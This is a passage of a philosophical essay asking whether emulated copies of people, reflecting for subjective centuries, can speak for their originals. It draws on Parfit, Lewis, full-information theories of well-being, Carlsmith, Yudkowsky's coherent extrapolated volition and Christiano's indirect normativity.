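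Armstrong also worries about isolation. If someone proposed to lock a group of researchers in a house without the internet for ten years and then act on whatever they concluded, most people would immediately see what could go wrong. He thinks people are less critical when the house is a computer simulation, although a simulation would probably be stranger and more isolating. Researchers today work in many institutions with different cultures and get constant feedback from people outside. Emulations would lose most of that, and they might also know that somebody could adjust their moods or tiredness.

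Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the same problems, replied that copies with thousands of years could spend the first few working out how to protect themselves from drift. He thought it more urgent to get the social arrangements right at the start, since a person who thought alone for even a few years would probably go mad. Armstrong had found problems in such plans that other people had missed, and he still expected to fail if he had to prevent his own drift with only what was available inside the simulation.

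Dai also replied that ordinary life causes drift too. He expected the real world to become quite alien before long, with its own pressures on people's values. A carefully designed virtual environment might then be the safer place to think, and the sooner people entered it, the better.

Dai's comparison between two ways of spending 300 years is a good answer to anyone who treats staying outside as the safe choice. If nobody ran the emulations, humanity would still be changed by technology, advertising, wars and fashion over the next 300 years, and few people alive today would endorse everything that resulted. A virtual society with honest information and no poverty might do better. But only 110 days pass for the originals in the example, and the comparison doesn't settle whether the copies would still speak for them. Both societies could drift less than we fear and still end up with values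 far from those of today's public.

### Would their values harden instead?

The opposite prediction is that the copies would soon stop changing. Another participant in the discussion with Armstrong and Dai said he was more afraid of values becoming fixed in the wrong position. He had in mind people who form a closed outlook in youth, keep it for life and have nothing new to tell anyone.

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about what a society of emulations might be like, expects something similar to happen to emulated minds. An emulation's body does not wear out, and it can run for as long as somebody pays for the hardware. But Hanson thinks its mind would become less flexible with experience, just as a large computer program becomes harder to modify after years of accumulated changes. He expects older emulations to struggle with new kinds of work, and eventually to retire and leave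 it to younger copies.

Hanson's claim is a reason to doubt the example's assumption that the copies remain able to learn for 300 years. If he is right, the copies might spend most of the last two centuries repeating what they decided in the first. Their final verdict would then be less valuable than 300 years of thought suggests. It might also be closer to what their originals believe, because the copies would have stopped changing their views sooner.

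Studies of ageing do not settle the matter. Sears and Funk found that attitudes became more stable as people grew older. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys from 1956 to 1980 to test two versions of this idea. In the first, people become gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. In the second, they are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become resistant and stay that way. The results supported the second version and contradicted the first. Kiley and Vaisey's data are more mixed. About half of their 183 questions showed some lasting change but no consistent difference between younger and older people, and on eight questions younger people changed less than older people.

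If impressionability does drop sharply and early, most of the copies would already have settled values on the first day, because the organisers drew them from the adult population. But nobody knows why the drop happens. If the cause lies in the young brain, the copies of older people would keep their adult resistance unless engineers deliberately changed it. If the cause is the situation of young people, the copies might become impressionable again. Sears and Levy mention in *Childhood and Adult Political Development* that young adults may be more open to influence because they are somewhat unmoored in society. A 60-year-old copy that lost its job, family, neighbours and country in one day would be even more unmoored than they are.

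The justices are evidence against a simple version of hardening. They were mature professionals when they joined the Court, and most of them still changed their views. O'Connor started to change only after ten years, and Blackmun made his declaration on the death penalty at an age when Hanson's theory predicts very little flexibility. But they remained in contact with the world, and each retirement brought a new colleague with different arguments.

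Drift could also be followed by hardening. The copies might change quickly during their first decades, while everything around them was new, and then settle into whatever outlook they had reached. That would be the worst combination for representativeness, because the copies would move away from the public early and then be too rigid to move back.

### Old news and no new generations

Over three subjective centuries, copies running at 1,000 times human speed would receive only 110 days of news from the culture they came from. They could keep all its books and films, but the films would come to seem as remote to them as eighteenth-century letters seem to people now.

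Isolation removes what sustains many commitments. In the General Social Survey, changes in party membership or churchgoing were more likely to last than changes in private opinion, and Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people and institutions help to maintain them. A copy whose loyalty to a party had depended on elections might have nothing to be loyal to after fifty years. The Bennington women could marry people who shared their politics, but a copy with rare convictions would always have to choose its friends from the same 499 companions.

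The copies would also miss one of the main ways societies change. In a 1972 survey, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey think much change of this kind happens because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Suppose 60 percent of a population supports a law and nobody ever changes their mind. If young people, of whom only 20 percent support the law, gradually replace half the population, support falls to 40 percent. Kiley and Vaisey think recent change in American opinion on legalising marijuana happened mostly this way, but that many individuals changed their views on gay marriage.

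The copies don't die, so their society's values could change only if members changed their minds. A society of 500 people born before 2010 might therefore change less in 300 years than an ordinary society does, because its members would still be there to defend opinions that would otherwise have died with them. That would keep the copies closer to their originals, but it would also preserve any moral mistakes the originals had made. If the group lost an opinion by chance, there would be no newcomers to bring it back.

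Organisers could let the copies raise children. The children would consider old questions afresh, but they would have no originals, and by the end they might greatly outnumber the copies that have them. Alternatively, the organisers could add new emulations of living people every few subjective decades. The newcomers would be better company for anyone who missed the outside world, but they would come from the same 110 days as the first 500 and share their early twenty-first-century outlook.

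## Whether the copy is still the person after centuries

Suppose Marta, one of the 500 originals, was 40 when the engineers scanned her. On day 110 she learns that her copy voted against settling other star systems, though she is in favour of it. If the copy is just one member of the sample, its vote should mean no more to her than any of the other 499. But she may feel that this vote has a special claim on her, because the copy is Marta too and has had longer to think. People don't need permission to speak for themselves, so if the copy and Marta are the same person, it can speak for her without asking.

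### Connections and chains

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes two relations between a person at one time and a person at another. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief, desire or trait. It comes in degrees. Marta today may have thousands of these links to herself yesterday, but far fewer to herself at 20.

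Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Marta may remember nothing about a certain Tuesday twenty years ago, but on Wednesday she remembered some of Tuesday, on Thursday she remembered some of Wednesday, and so on up to today. Parfit counts connectedness over a day as strong if there are at least half as many direct connections as hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He thinks the threshold can't be defined more precisely because connectedness is a matter of degree.

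This threshold is easy to meet. Someone who kept only half of her connections from each day to the next would have fewer than one in a thousand left after ten days, but each link in the chain would still be strong enough. With a much slower loss, suppose that each day a copy loses a fraction q of the connections it still has to the day of the scan. After d days, the share remaining is

(1 − q)^d.

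If q is one in 10,000, the copy keeps 96 percent after a year, 48 percent after 20 years and about one in 57,000 after 300 years. Each stage of the copy is very similar to the one before it, but the last has almost nothing in common with the first. Real losses would be less regular, and some memories or values might never fade.

Engineers could give the copies perfect records of their early lives, but consulting a record is different from remembering. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious and is later told what his companion shouted just before the fall. Years later the climber seems to remember hearing the shout, but he only remembers being told about it. A copy that had read its records often enough could make the same mistake about its childhood.

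Parfit uses psychological continuity to define personal identity because identity is transitive. If Marta at 40 is the same person as Marta at 30, and Marta at 30 is the same person as Marta at 20, then Marta at 40 is the same person as Marta at 20. Strong connectedness is not transitive, but continuity is, because it consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Under Parfit's Psychological Criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.

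Even before any time has passed, the copy lacks the normal cause of psychological continuity, which is the survival of a particular brain. Anyone who thinks identity requires the same brain, or continuity with its normal cause, will say that the copy was never Marta. Other versions of the criterion accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit thinks we need not choose between these versions. He compares the case to an artificial eye that gives a blind person experiences just like sight. We could argue about whether this was really seeing, but it would be just as good.

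### Methuselah's limit

David Lewis, another philosopher, did not think a chain was enough. In *Survival and Identity*, a person is made up of person-stages, or short slices of a life, and each stage must be suitably related to all the others. Lewis's test case is the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. Lewis supposes that new memories crowd out Methuselah's old ones and that his opinions and character change, until hardly anything of the earlier man is left. For illustration, Lewis sets the limit at 137 years, so stages further apart than that belong to different people, even though they are part of the same long life.

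By this limit, after 137 subjective years, or about day 50 outside, Marta's copy is no longer the woman the engineers scanned. The copy that votes in year 300 is not the same person as any of its stages before year 163. The 137-year limit is arbitrary, and a copy with a better memory or a steadier character might deserve a longer one. But the limit would have to be more than twice as long for the copy that votes to count as the scanned woman.

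Most philosophers who explain identity psychologically would reject the limit. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?*, a 2001 paper critical of Lewis, describes the standard view as allowing a future person to be you without any direct connection to you. On that view, the copy could still be Marta in year 300, unless copying itself rules this out.

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit agrees with the standard view that identity is all-or-nothing, but denies that identity is what matters. He thinks connectedness matters as well as continuity, and that connectedness weakens even in lives of ordinary length. He therefore sees nothing irrational in caring less about your distant future because fewer of your present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. Marta could likewise grant that her copy is continuous with her and still give its verdict little weight as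 a guide to what she wants.

We may not need to decide whether the copy is still Marta. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) compares people to nations. Once historians know how far England's people and political system changed after the Norman Conquest, they do not have to discover, as a separate fact, whether the old nation survived. If a person is like a nation in this respect, someone who knew every connection between Marta and her copy would know everything relevant. Those who believe that identity is a further fact, beyond these connections, will disagree. They think there must be a definite answer even if nobody can find it.

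### The Russian and his wife

In Parfit's best-known example of a divided life, which involves only one body, a young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

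Years later he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him. Addiction and extreme pain would be exceptions because they cloud judgment, but Parfit stipulates that the wife does not think her husband's judgment is clouded. She can therefore refuse him without breaking the ordinary rule only if the man who asks is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She may see the middle-aged cynic as a later self of the young man she married, and feel that doing what he asks would betray the young man.

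The husband has the better claim to be the same person as the young man, since an unbroken chain joins them. His wife is a different person, but she is the better one to ask what the young man wanted. She knows his ideals and still takes them seriously, and he chose her to defend them. She therefore represents him better than the husband, who is trying to undo his wishes.

The example is persuasive partly because we tend to admire the young man's ideals. Suppose instead that he believes in serfdom and makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. If he later comes to see that serfdom is wrong, few of us would want her to hold him to his earlier view. She would still be right about what the young man had wanted, but that would not seem a good reason to keep people in bondage. Deciding who can speak for an earlier self therefore doesn't settle whose judgment should prevail.

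Parfit also points out that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help you and your children, but it is less clear that I can bind my own later selves, any more than I can bind another person. If the copies pledged on the first day to speak only for their originals, that pledge might bind them only weakly after 250 years. A promise from the organisers to the people they scanned would be more secure, because the organisers would be only 110 days older when they had to keep it.

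Parfit considers cases in which the person who receives a promise changes faster than the person who makes it. The promiser may then feel committed to the earlier self and think that the later self cannot waive the commitment. Parfit expected such cases to be rare. Here all 500 copies would change far faster than the organisers, who could reasonably regard their promises as still owed to the people as they were when scanned.

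### Two continuers

The Russian's wife had to rely on her memory of the young man because he was gone, but Marta still exists. Copying her created a branch, so on day 110 there are two people whose lives continue from the scan. One has been going to work and is about four months older, and the other is three centuries older.

Parfit imagines a similar case, in which a machine records every cell in his body and builds an exact Replica on Mars. The machine normally destroys the body it scans, but a new model leaves him alive on Earth with heart damage that will kill him within days. He talks to his Replica by two-way television, and the Replica promises to love his wife, help care for his children and finish his book. But it seems clear to Parfit that they are different people, since the Replica feels nothing when he pinches himself.

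The Replica offers some consolation because it still has all of Parfit's intentions and loves the same people. Marta's copy could have offered the same consolation on the first afternoon. After 300 years, it might not want to finish anything Marta had started. The man in Parfit's story also needs somebody to take over his life, whereas Marta is still living hers.

Branching makes it harder for either the copy or Marta to claim to be the woman who entered the scanner. If identity requires a chain that doesn't branch, and a scan is an acceptable kind of cause, then neither of them is that woman. This is a strange result, since Marta simply went home after the scan. If only the normal cause is acceptable, Marta is that woman and the copy is not.

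Lewis avoids the strange result by saying that there were two people all along, who shared every stage of their lives until they separated. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he asks what such people can want before they separate. They share one mind, so neither can want something for themselves alone. Their desire to survive must be either the weak desire, "Let at least one of us survive", or the strong desire, "Let all of us survive". His example is an insurance scheme from a novel, in which technicians record your mind from time to time and play the latest recording into a new body if you die. Anyone who would be satisfied with this scheme has mainly the weak desire.

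The same distinction applies to having a say in humanity's future. If the woman in the scanner wanted only for at least one of her continuers to have a say, the copy's vote satisfies that wish. But Parfit objects to Lewis that when one continuer dies and the other lives, the survivor seems to be "the wrong person" to satisfy the dead one's desire to survive. Marta has a similar complaint, because someone who shared her past has voted but she has not, and she must live with the result. The weak desire may be all we have when the alternative is death, but it is less plausible that this is all people want from a vote.

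Degrees of connectedness let us compare the continuers without deciding which is identical to the scanned woman. At the rate of loss assumed earlier, Marta on day 110 still has about 99 percent of her connections to that woman, while the copy has almost none. Marta has most of the same plans and attachments, so she can say what the scanned woman wanted largely by saying what she wants herself. The copy would have to reconstruct what the woman wanted, as a historian would.

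To get from this difference to a stronger claim, we need a principle that Parfit (1973) states but does not defend: when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to give it less importance, and in extreme cases none. Most of us, for example, believe we owe less to a remote cousin than to a sister. Parfit suggests that a convict who has changed greatly since his crime may likewise deserve less punishment, much as an accomplice deserves less if he had only a small part in the crime. By the same reasoning, a copy's right to speak for the scanned person would shrink as the connections between them weakened.

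This gives Marta no permanent advantage for being made of flesh. Just after the scan, she and the copy knew equally well what the scanned woman wanted. If Marta had joined a sect on the second day and given up all her earlier beliefs, while the copy had run for only an hour, the copy would be the closer continuer and the better one to ask. Marta's claim is stronger on day 110 only because much less has happened to her than to the copy.

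### Why continuity might be enough

Someone who thinks continuity suffices would object that we do not usually rank people's claims by connectedness. A woman of 90 may share very little with the child she was at 10, but nobody would use her childhood diary to overrule her. She speaks for herself because she is the latest stage of her life, however much she has changed. Marta's copy could make the same argument. It thought about the question for 300 years, changed its mind one step at a time, and remained continuous with the woman in the scanner throughout.

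In an ordinary life this rule works because there is only one latest stage, and the 10-year-old is no longer there to disagree. After a branch there are two latest stages, and the rule gives both the right to speak. It can support the copy's right to speak for itself, but it cannot make the copy's view Marta's view. To prefer the copy's view, we would need a separate argument, one that does not depend on identity, that longer reflection gives the copy more authority.

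A person may continue to exist without keeping his memories or character, according to an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams that Parfit (1984) recounts. A surgeon tells a prisoner that he will be in agony during an operation. While he is in pain, the surgeon will erase his memories, then give him apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and finally give him Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems to give the prisoner a reason to stop dreading the pain. Williams concludes that the prisoner would continue to exist, because his brain would.

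Parfit thinks the argument doesn't establish this, since a series of very small changes could turn one person into another without any sharp boundary between them. If Williams is right, the man at the end of the operation is still the prisoner, and has good reason to want the pain to stop. But he now has Napoleon's politics, so his views are no guide to what the prisoner's were. If identity can survive so much change, then proof that the copy is Marta would give her very little evidence about whether its vote expresses anything she cares about.

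### Representing people you are not

A representative does not have to be the same person as the one they represent, and most are not. Voters choose a delegate to speak for them and can choose somebody else next time. Under a power of attorney, one person authorises another to sign contracts or manage money on her behalf. The agent is supposed to follow her instructions and protect her interests, and she can normally withdraw the authority while she can make her own decisions.

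The random sample didn't depend on identity either, since a farmer in a mini-public helps represent thousands of farmers she has never met. Even if all 500 copies had become different people by year 137, the sample could still have output representativeness. The loss of identity would weaken only the claim that Marta should accept the verdict because it is her own.

Without that claim, the copy needs the same kinds of support as other representatives. It could have Marta's authority, if she asked it to speak for her and has not changed her mind. It could also reliably understand what she wants, perhaps from records and from talking to her. A copy with both might represent her well on a particular matter even if it disagreed with her, as a good lawyer can. But agreeing to be scanned does not obviously give a copy that authority, and 300 years of thinking about what humanity should do would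 not necessarily teach it what Marta wants.

The claim that the copy is still Marta is attractive because it would make this support unnecessary. If the copy were Marta's agent, she could dismiss it. If it were Marta herself, it could answer that it needed no instructions, and that she was only an earlier, less thoughtful version of itself. Parfit suspected that belief in a special fact of identity makes self-interest seem more compelling than any moral principle. The same belief could make Marta defer to a copy that is now a stranger to her, when she would ask any other stranger for reasons.

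## Whether a better-informed successor's verdict binds the original

Elias, another of the 500 originals, prays every morning, fasts on the days his religious tradition appoints and is teaching his daughter the prayers he learned from his grandmother. His copy began with the same faith, then spent 200 subjective years studying the history and philosophy of the tradition and its rivals. When the copy left the tradition, 73 days had passed outside and Elias was still praying every morning.

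An idealized successor is the person an emulation may become after learning more and reflecting for longer, considered apart from the original. Even if Elias's copy is no longer Elias, it might have authority over him because of what it has learned, just as a doctor can have authority over a patient. But a doctor tells patients how to get well, which they already want, whereas the successor might tell Elias to stop wanting something central to his life.

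### What an informed self would want for you

People can want things that would be bad for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Cases like this have led many philosophers to full-information accounts, on which something is good for a person because she would want it if she knew all the relevant facts. In ideal-adviser accounts, the informed version of the person advises the actual one.

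Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains part of the attraction of tying our good to our own motivations. This makes it easy to see why we take an interest in our good, whereas we could reasonably ask why we should pursue a good unrelated to anything we cared about.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells the example of a Harvard professor weighing a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt requires only the information available at the time, as Rosati (1995) points out, so the professor does not have to imagine being omniscient.

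Peter Railton's version is more demanding. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his essays, quotes the central thought experiment. Take an actual person, A, and add full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Call the result A+. Then

X is good for A if A+ would want A to want X.

The better-informed successor may want something quite different for itself than it wants for the original. A chess grandmaster might love a complicated opening and still want a beginner to learn a simple one.

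On Railton's account, the successor's departure from the tradition is therefore not yet advice to Elias. The successor no longer prays, but it may want Elias to continue, because his marriage and friendships are bound up with his congregation and he doesn't have two centuries to build another way of life. The copies' vote against settling other star systems likewise records only what the copies want. The organisers would have to ask them separately what they want their originals to want.

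If the successor really were A+ and advised Elias to leave, leaving would be good for him even if he hated the idea. Brandt's test might give a more mixed result. Suppose Elias keeps one fast because he believes the tradition's founder began it, then learns from records that officials introduced it 400 years later to save grain. He might lose his desire to keep that fast but still want to pray with his daughter as much as before.

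The successor at best approximates either philosopher's ideal. After 200 years of study it is still far short of full information, and its 499 companions have influenced it in ways unrelated to evidence. Both accounts also concern only what is good for Elias. He might accept that he would be better off without his faith and keep it anyway out of duty to God, as people give up their own good for their children.

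### Comparing lives from the inside

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that such accounts are unworkable because nobody could be informed in the way they require. To compare two lives properly, an adviser has to know what each is like to live, which a description may not convey.

The adviser could live the lives one after another, but some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what else society has to offer. An adviser who remembered a dozen other lives would not have the same experience. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. One mind would then suddenly hold a great many lives, each with its own sense of what matters, and we have no reason to expect that mind to judge well between them. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes,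 Sobel says that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Connie Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin's (1995) review, which has the same title, explains her argument by comparison with choosing ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change your taste for peach, so one person can try both and choose. But someone choosing between becoming attentive to other people's feelings and becoming deliberately insensitive to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

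Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also thinks her arguments apply only to accounts that require the adviser to know everything about the options. If the adviser had to know only what the actual person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account herself. This reply preserves something like Brandt's version but gives up the idea of an adviser who has experienced every possible life.

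Elias's successor has to compare only two ways of life, and it has lived both, which gives it an advantage over Elias, who has never been without faith. But it now remembers its prayers as someone who thinks nobody was listening. It may recall that they brought peace but no longer feel why. Another copy might have started without religion and joined the tradition after equally long study. If the two disagreed, their experience of both lives could not settle which of them was right.

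### An adviser the original need not accept

Rosati also asks why the actual person should listen to an ideal adviser, even if one could exist. She thinks that a person's good must be connected to what that person cares about. But to understand every option, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and those capacities may bring different concerns.

Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser has to empathise with them, and so comes to want her to stop. The woman herself has no empathy, so her adviser's wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want her to.

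Murphy connects this kind of worry with an objection to John Rawls, who based principles of justice on a contract that people would make in an imaginary situation. Critics asked how a decision by imaginary people could bind real ones. You haven't signed a contract merely because you would have signed it, and similarly, Elias has not left his tradition merely because he would leave it after 200 years of study.

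*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis that defends full-information accounts against Rosati, counts personal ideals among a person's existing motivations. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser tells her how to become the person she already wants to be. This is a good answer for her, but it weakens the case that the successor's verdict binds Elias, because Elias's ideal is to become more devout.

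Railton's wording also helps, since A+ has to consider what would be good for A as he is. But an adviser can understand someone without sympathizing with him. Sobel worried that an idealized self might see its ordinary self's life as we would see living with severe brain damage, and might even think death preferable. After centuries of study, the successor might feel similarly about Elias. To avoid this, the theory would have to require the adviser to care about Elias in the right way, and we would then need to know what that way is.

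A more promising reply limits what the adviser may recommend. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self cannot want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want. I could rationally come to want it only through information that my informed self could reliably convey to me. The successor can show Elias the evidence if it left because it discovered that a founding document was forged. But if it left because of an outlook that took two centuries to acquire, it cannot reasonably want him to leave now. This makes the adviser less powerful, but Elias could at least understand the reasons for the advice he follows.

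### Whether there is anything to be right about

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that these theories have any good reason to replace actual desires with informed ones. He compares this to repairing a watch, which we do because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch is more likely to be right. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be correct and we would have no reason to repair it.

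Full-information accounts hold that a person's desires determine what is good for her. Enoch presents a dilemma for these accounts. If her actual desires determine it, the theory has a natural motivation but gives terrible answers, such as that the doomed marriage is good for the woman. If only her informed desires do, the answers improve, but the obvious reason for preferring informed desires is that they are better at detecting what was already good, which conflicts with the claim that desires determine it.

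Enoch argues that two further reasons for idealizing are not enough. One is that it gives better answers, which he thinks is insufficient because many different theories could be made to fit the same answers. The other is that people try to imagine their options fully before deciding, but people who do this usually think they are finding out what is valuable. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, as many defenders of idealization do.

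In his 2009 reply, Sobel offers a reason he thinks Enoch missed. We want to know how people respond to an option as it really is. Someone carefully testing which ice cream you like best would have you rinse your mouth between flavours and make sure you were not still tasting toothpaste. These precautions help you find out what each flavour is like, but your favourite still depends entirely on you. Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig the answers would choose a fully informed adviser, because hardly anyone can predict what such an adviser would want. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again objecting that these philosophers count only some of our responses.

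Sobel's reply justifies giving people accurate information about their options, but not every other change they might undergo over 200 years. If Elias's successor left because it learned something about the tradition, the ice cream test is a fair comparison. If it left because it had become impatient with ritual, or because its friends found prayer embarrassing, then its taste has changed, and the test gives Elias no reason to adopt the new one.

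Elias would probably side with Enoch, because he believes that whether God exists does not depend on what he or his successor would want. He can then treat the successor's verdict like the reading on a watch, and the successor's long study gives him some reason to take it seriously. But he can also ask whether the successor is reliable on this question. If understanding God requires regular prayer, as Elias may believe, a successor that stopped praying may no longer be a reliable guide.

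If the successor is right that nobody hears Elias's prayers, Sobel's point applies too, because Elias wants to speak to a God who listens, and that was never possible. He might still want to pray for other reasons, but neither he nor his successor can assume that he would.

### Which idealized self?

Even if informed desires matter more than actual ones, there are many ways to inform a person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long leaned towards the view that what we should value depends on what idealized versions of us would value, but he came to doubt that any one version has special authority.

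He begins with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in one place in its program. Engineers could make it far more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. Humans instead have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict, which idealization is supposed to turn into consistent values. If your true values are whatever the process produces, you cannot judge the process by whether it preserved them.

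Carlsmith asks us to imagine an altruist who learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors turns its readers into egoists. If he read it, he would become an egoist and be glad of it. The book looks like brainwashing to him now, but it would look like insight after he read it. Elias could say the same about the books his successor read in its second century.

We might try to pick out the right process in any of three ways, and Carlsmith finds problems with each:

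- **By the facts alone.** The ideal self could simply be the one with full information. But facts do not say how much weight to give an elegant principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. The order of learning may also matter. Elias's copy might stay in the tradition if it reads the mystics before the historians, and leave if it reads the historians first.
- **By what you want now.** Elias might choose to study only under teachers he trusts. But people can be torn about how to reflect, and some would choose a method that keeps them ignorant for good. This approach would leave nobody able to say that they had chosen badly.
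- **By what your idealized self would want.** This is circular, because we first need to know which self is idealized. It is also too easy a test to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

Deliberation also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years would give a good answer, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years might correct it.

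One reply is that many different processes might reach the same conclusion. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen and that even partial agreement would be useful. He doubts, for example, that many of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Elias's possible successors might disagree about God, but believers and unbelievers might all tell him he was wrong to stop speaking to his sister when she married outside the tradition. That would be much better advice than any one successor's verdict on his faith.

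Some people add that we lose nothing by hoping the processes agree, because if they disagree, all outcomes are equally good. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this is true only for people without firm convictions. If Elias defers to a process that turns out to be arbitrary, he has given up his faith for nothing.

Carlsmith concludes that what you would value under other conditions is just another fact, and that you have to decide what to do about it. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be a villain, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self. On this view, Elias's successor is one possible adviser among many, and Elias can choose how far to trust it. But this answer makes Elias's choice final without explaining what would make it a good one. Carlsmith admits he has not worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

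### Coherent extrapolated volition

Philosophers use the idea of an ideal adviser to explain what is good for someone. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using a similar idea to decide what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

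The AI would extrapolate what all living people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes were coherent enough. Whether different people's wishes would converge is a separate problem from how reliably the AI can extrapolate one person's wishes. Yudkowsky describes three quantities for the second problem, which he calls provisional.

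| Quantity | What it measures | How it might appear in Elias's case |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | In 25 runs of his copy, 16 leave the tradition and 9 stay |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | He would regret leaving, and would also regret having stayed |
| Distance | How hard the wish would be to explain to the present person | He could see why his successor left only after years of study |

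At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to him only after extended education and argument. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* shows how large such gaps can be by comparing a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will end.

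Finding a wish outrageous does not make it distant. Elias may be horrified by the idea of leaving his tradition and still understand exactly what it means. Distance also differs from spread. If all 25 runs left the tradition for a reason he could never follow, the spread would be small but the distance large.

Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim to be acting on his behalf. By this standard, a friend who took the successor's side could argue with Elias but could not remove him from his congregation and claim that Elias wished it.

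Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate further, with different precautions. He suggests that distance and spread should weaken a positive instruction faster than a warning. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake, but a poor one for filling people's lives with it now. The successor's advice to leave the tradition would therefore count for little if Elias could not understand it, while a warning not to burn the tradition's only manuscripts would count for more. Yudkowsky later decided, in the same paper, that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make a bad design harder to replace.

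The clause about being more like the people we wish to be might change the result for Elias, because he wishes he were more devout. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He later learns that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger. An extrapolated Elias might likewise lose his belief in the tradition's miracles and become more committed to the charity and patience it taught him. If the successor who left had also stopped caring about those virtues, it might then be a poor guide to Elias's volition.

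Yudkowsky imagines that the AI's programmers are from al-Qaeda and are confident that everyone would accept Islam after enough reflection. He discusses a safeguard called the Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If these programmers used a Last Judge, he would want strong protections, because they might discover that everybody ends up an atheist and be tempted to interfere. But he does not think that the present should always have a veto. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including some abolitionists, who would have welcomed the end of slavery but recoiled from interracial marriage.

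Yudkowsky says that the verdict has "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Elias could accept this and keep his faith, but he would still have to live in a world that the AI had shaped according to the verdict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later described the proposal as suitable only for designers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

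### A goal that a simulated person would write

Yudkowsky left open how to define his idea precisely. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to do this for a related approach. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* explains the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, such as by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano's definition has four steps.

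1. Researchers choose a person and specify that person's brain as an exact mathematical object, for example by using detailed scans.
2. They specify a simple virtual environment containing a computer with unlimited memory and speed.
3. They define what the simulated person would do there. The person could think for as long as necessary, run many copies to help with the work, and build whole societies of researchers to check the results.
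4. The simulated person eventually writes down a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever function the person would write.

Nobody has to run this process, and no real computer could. Like a very remote digit of pi, its result has one correct value even if nobody can calculate it. The AI would estimate what the simulated person would write and act on that estimate. It might be unsure about most details but still be confident that the person would not want everyone killed.

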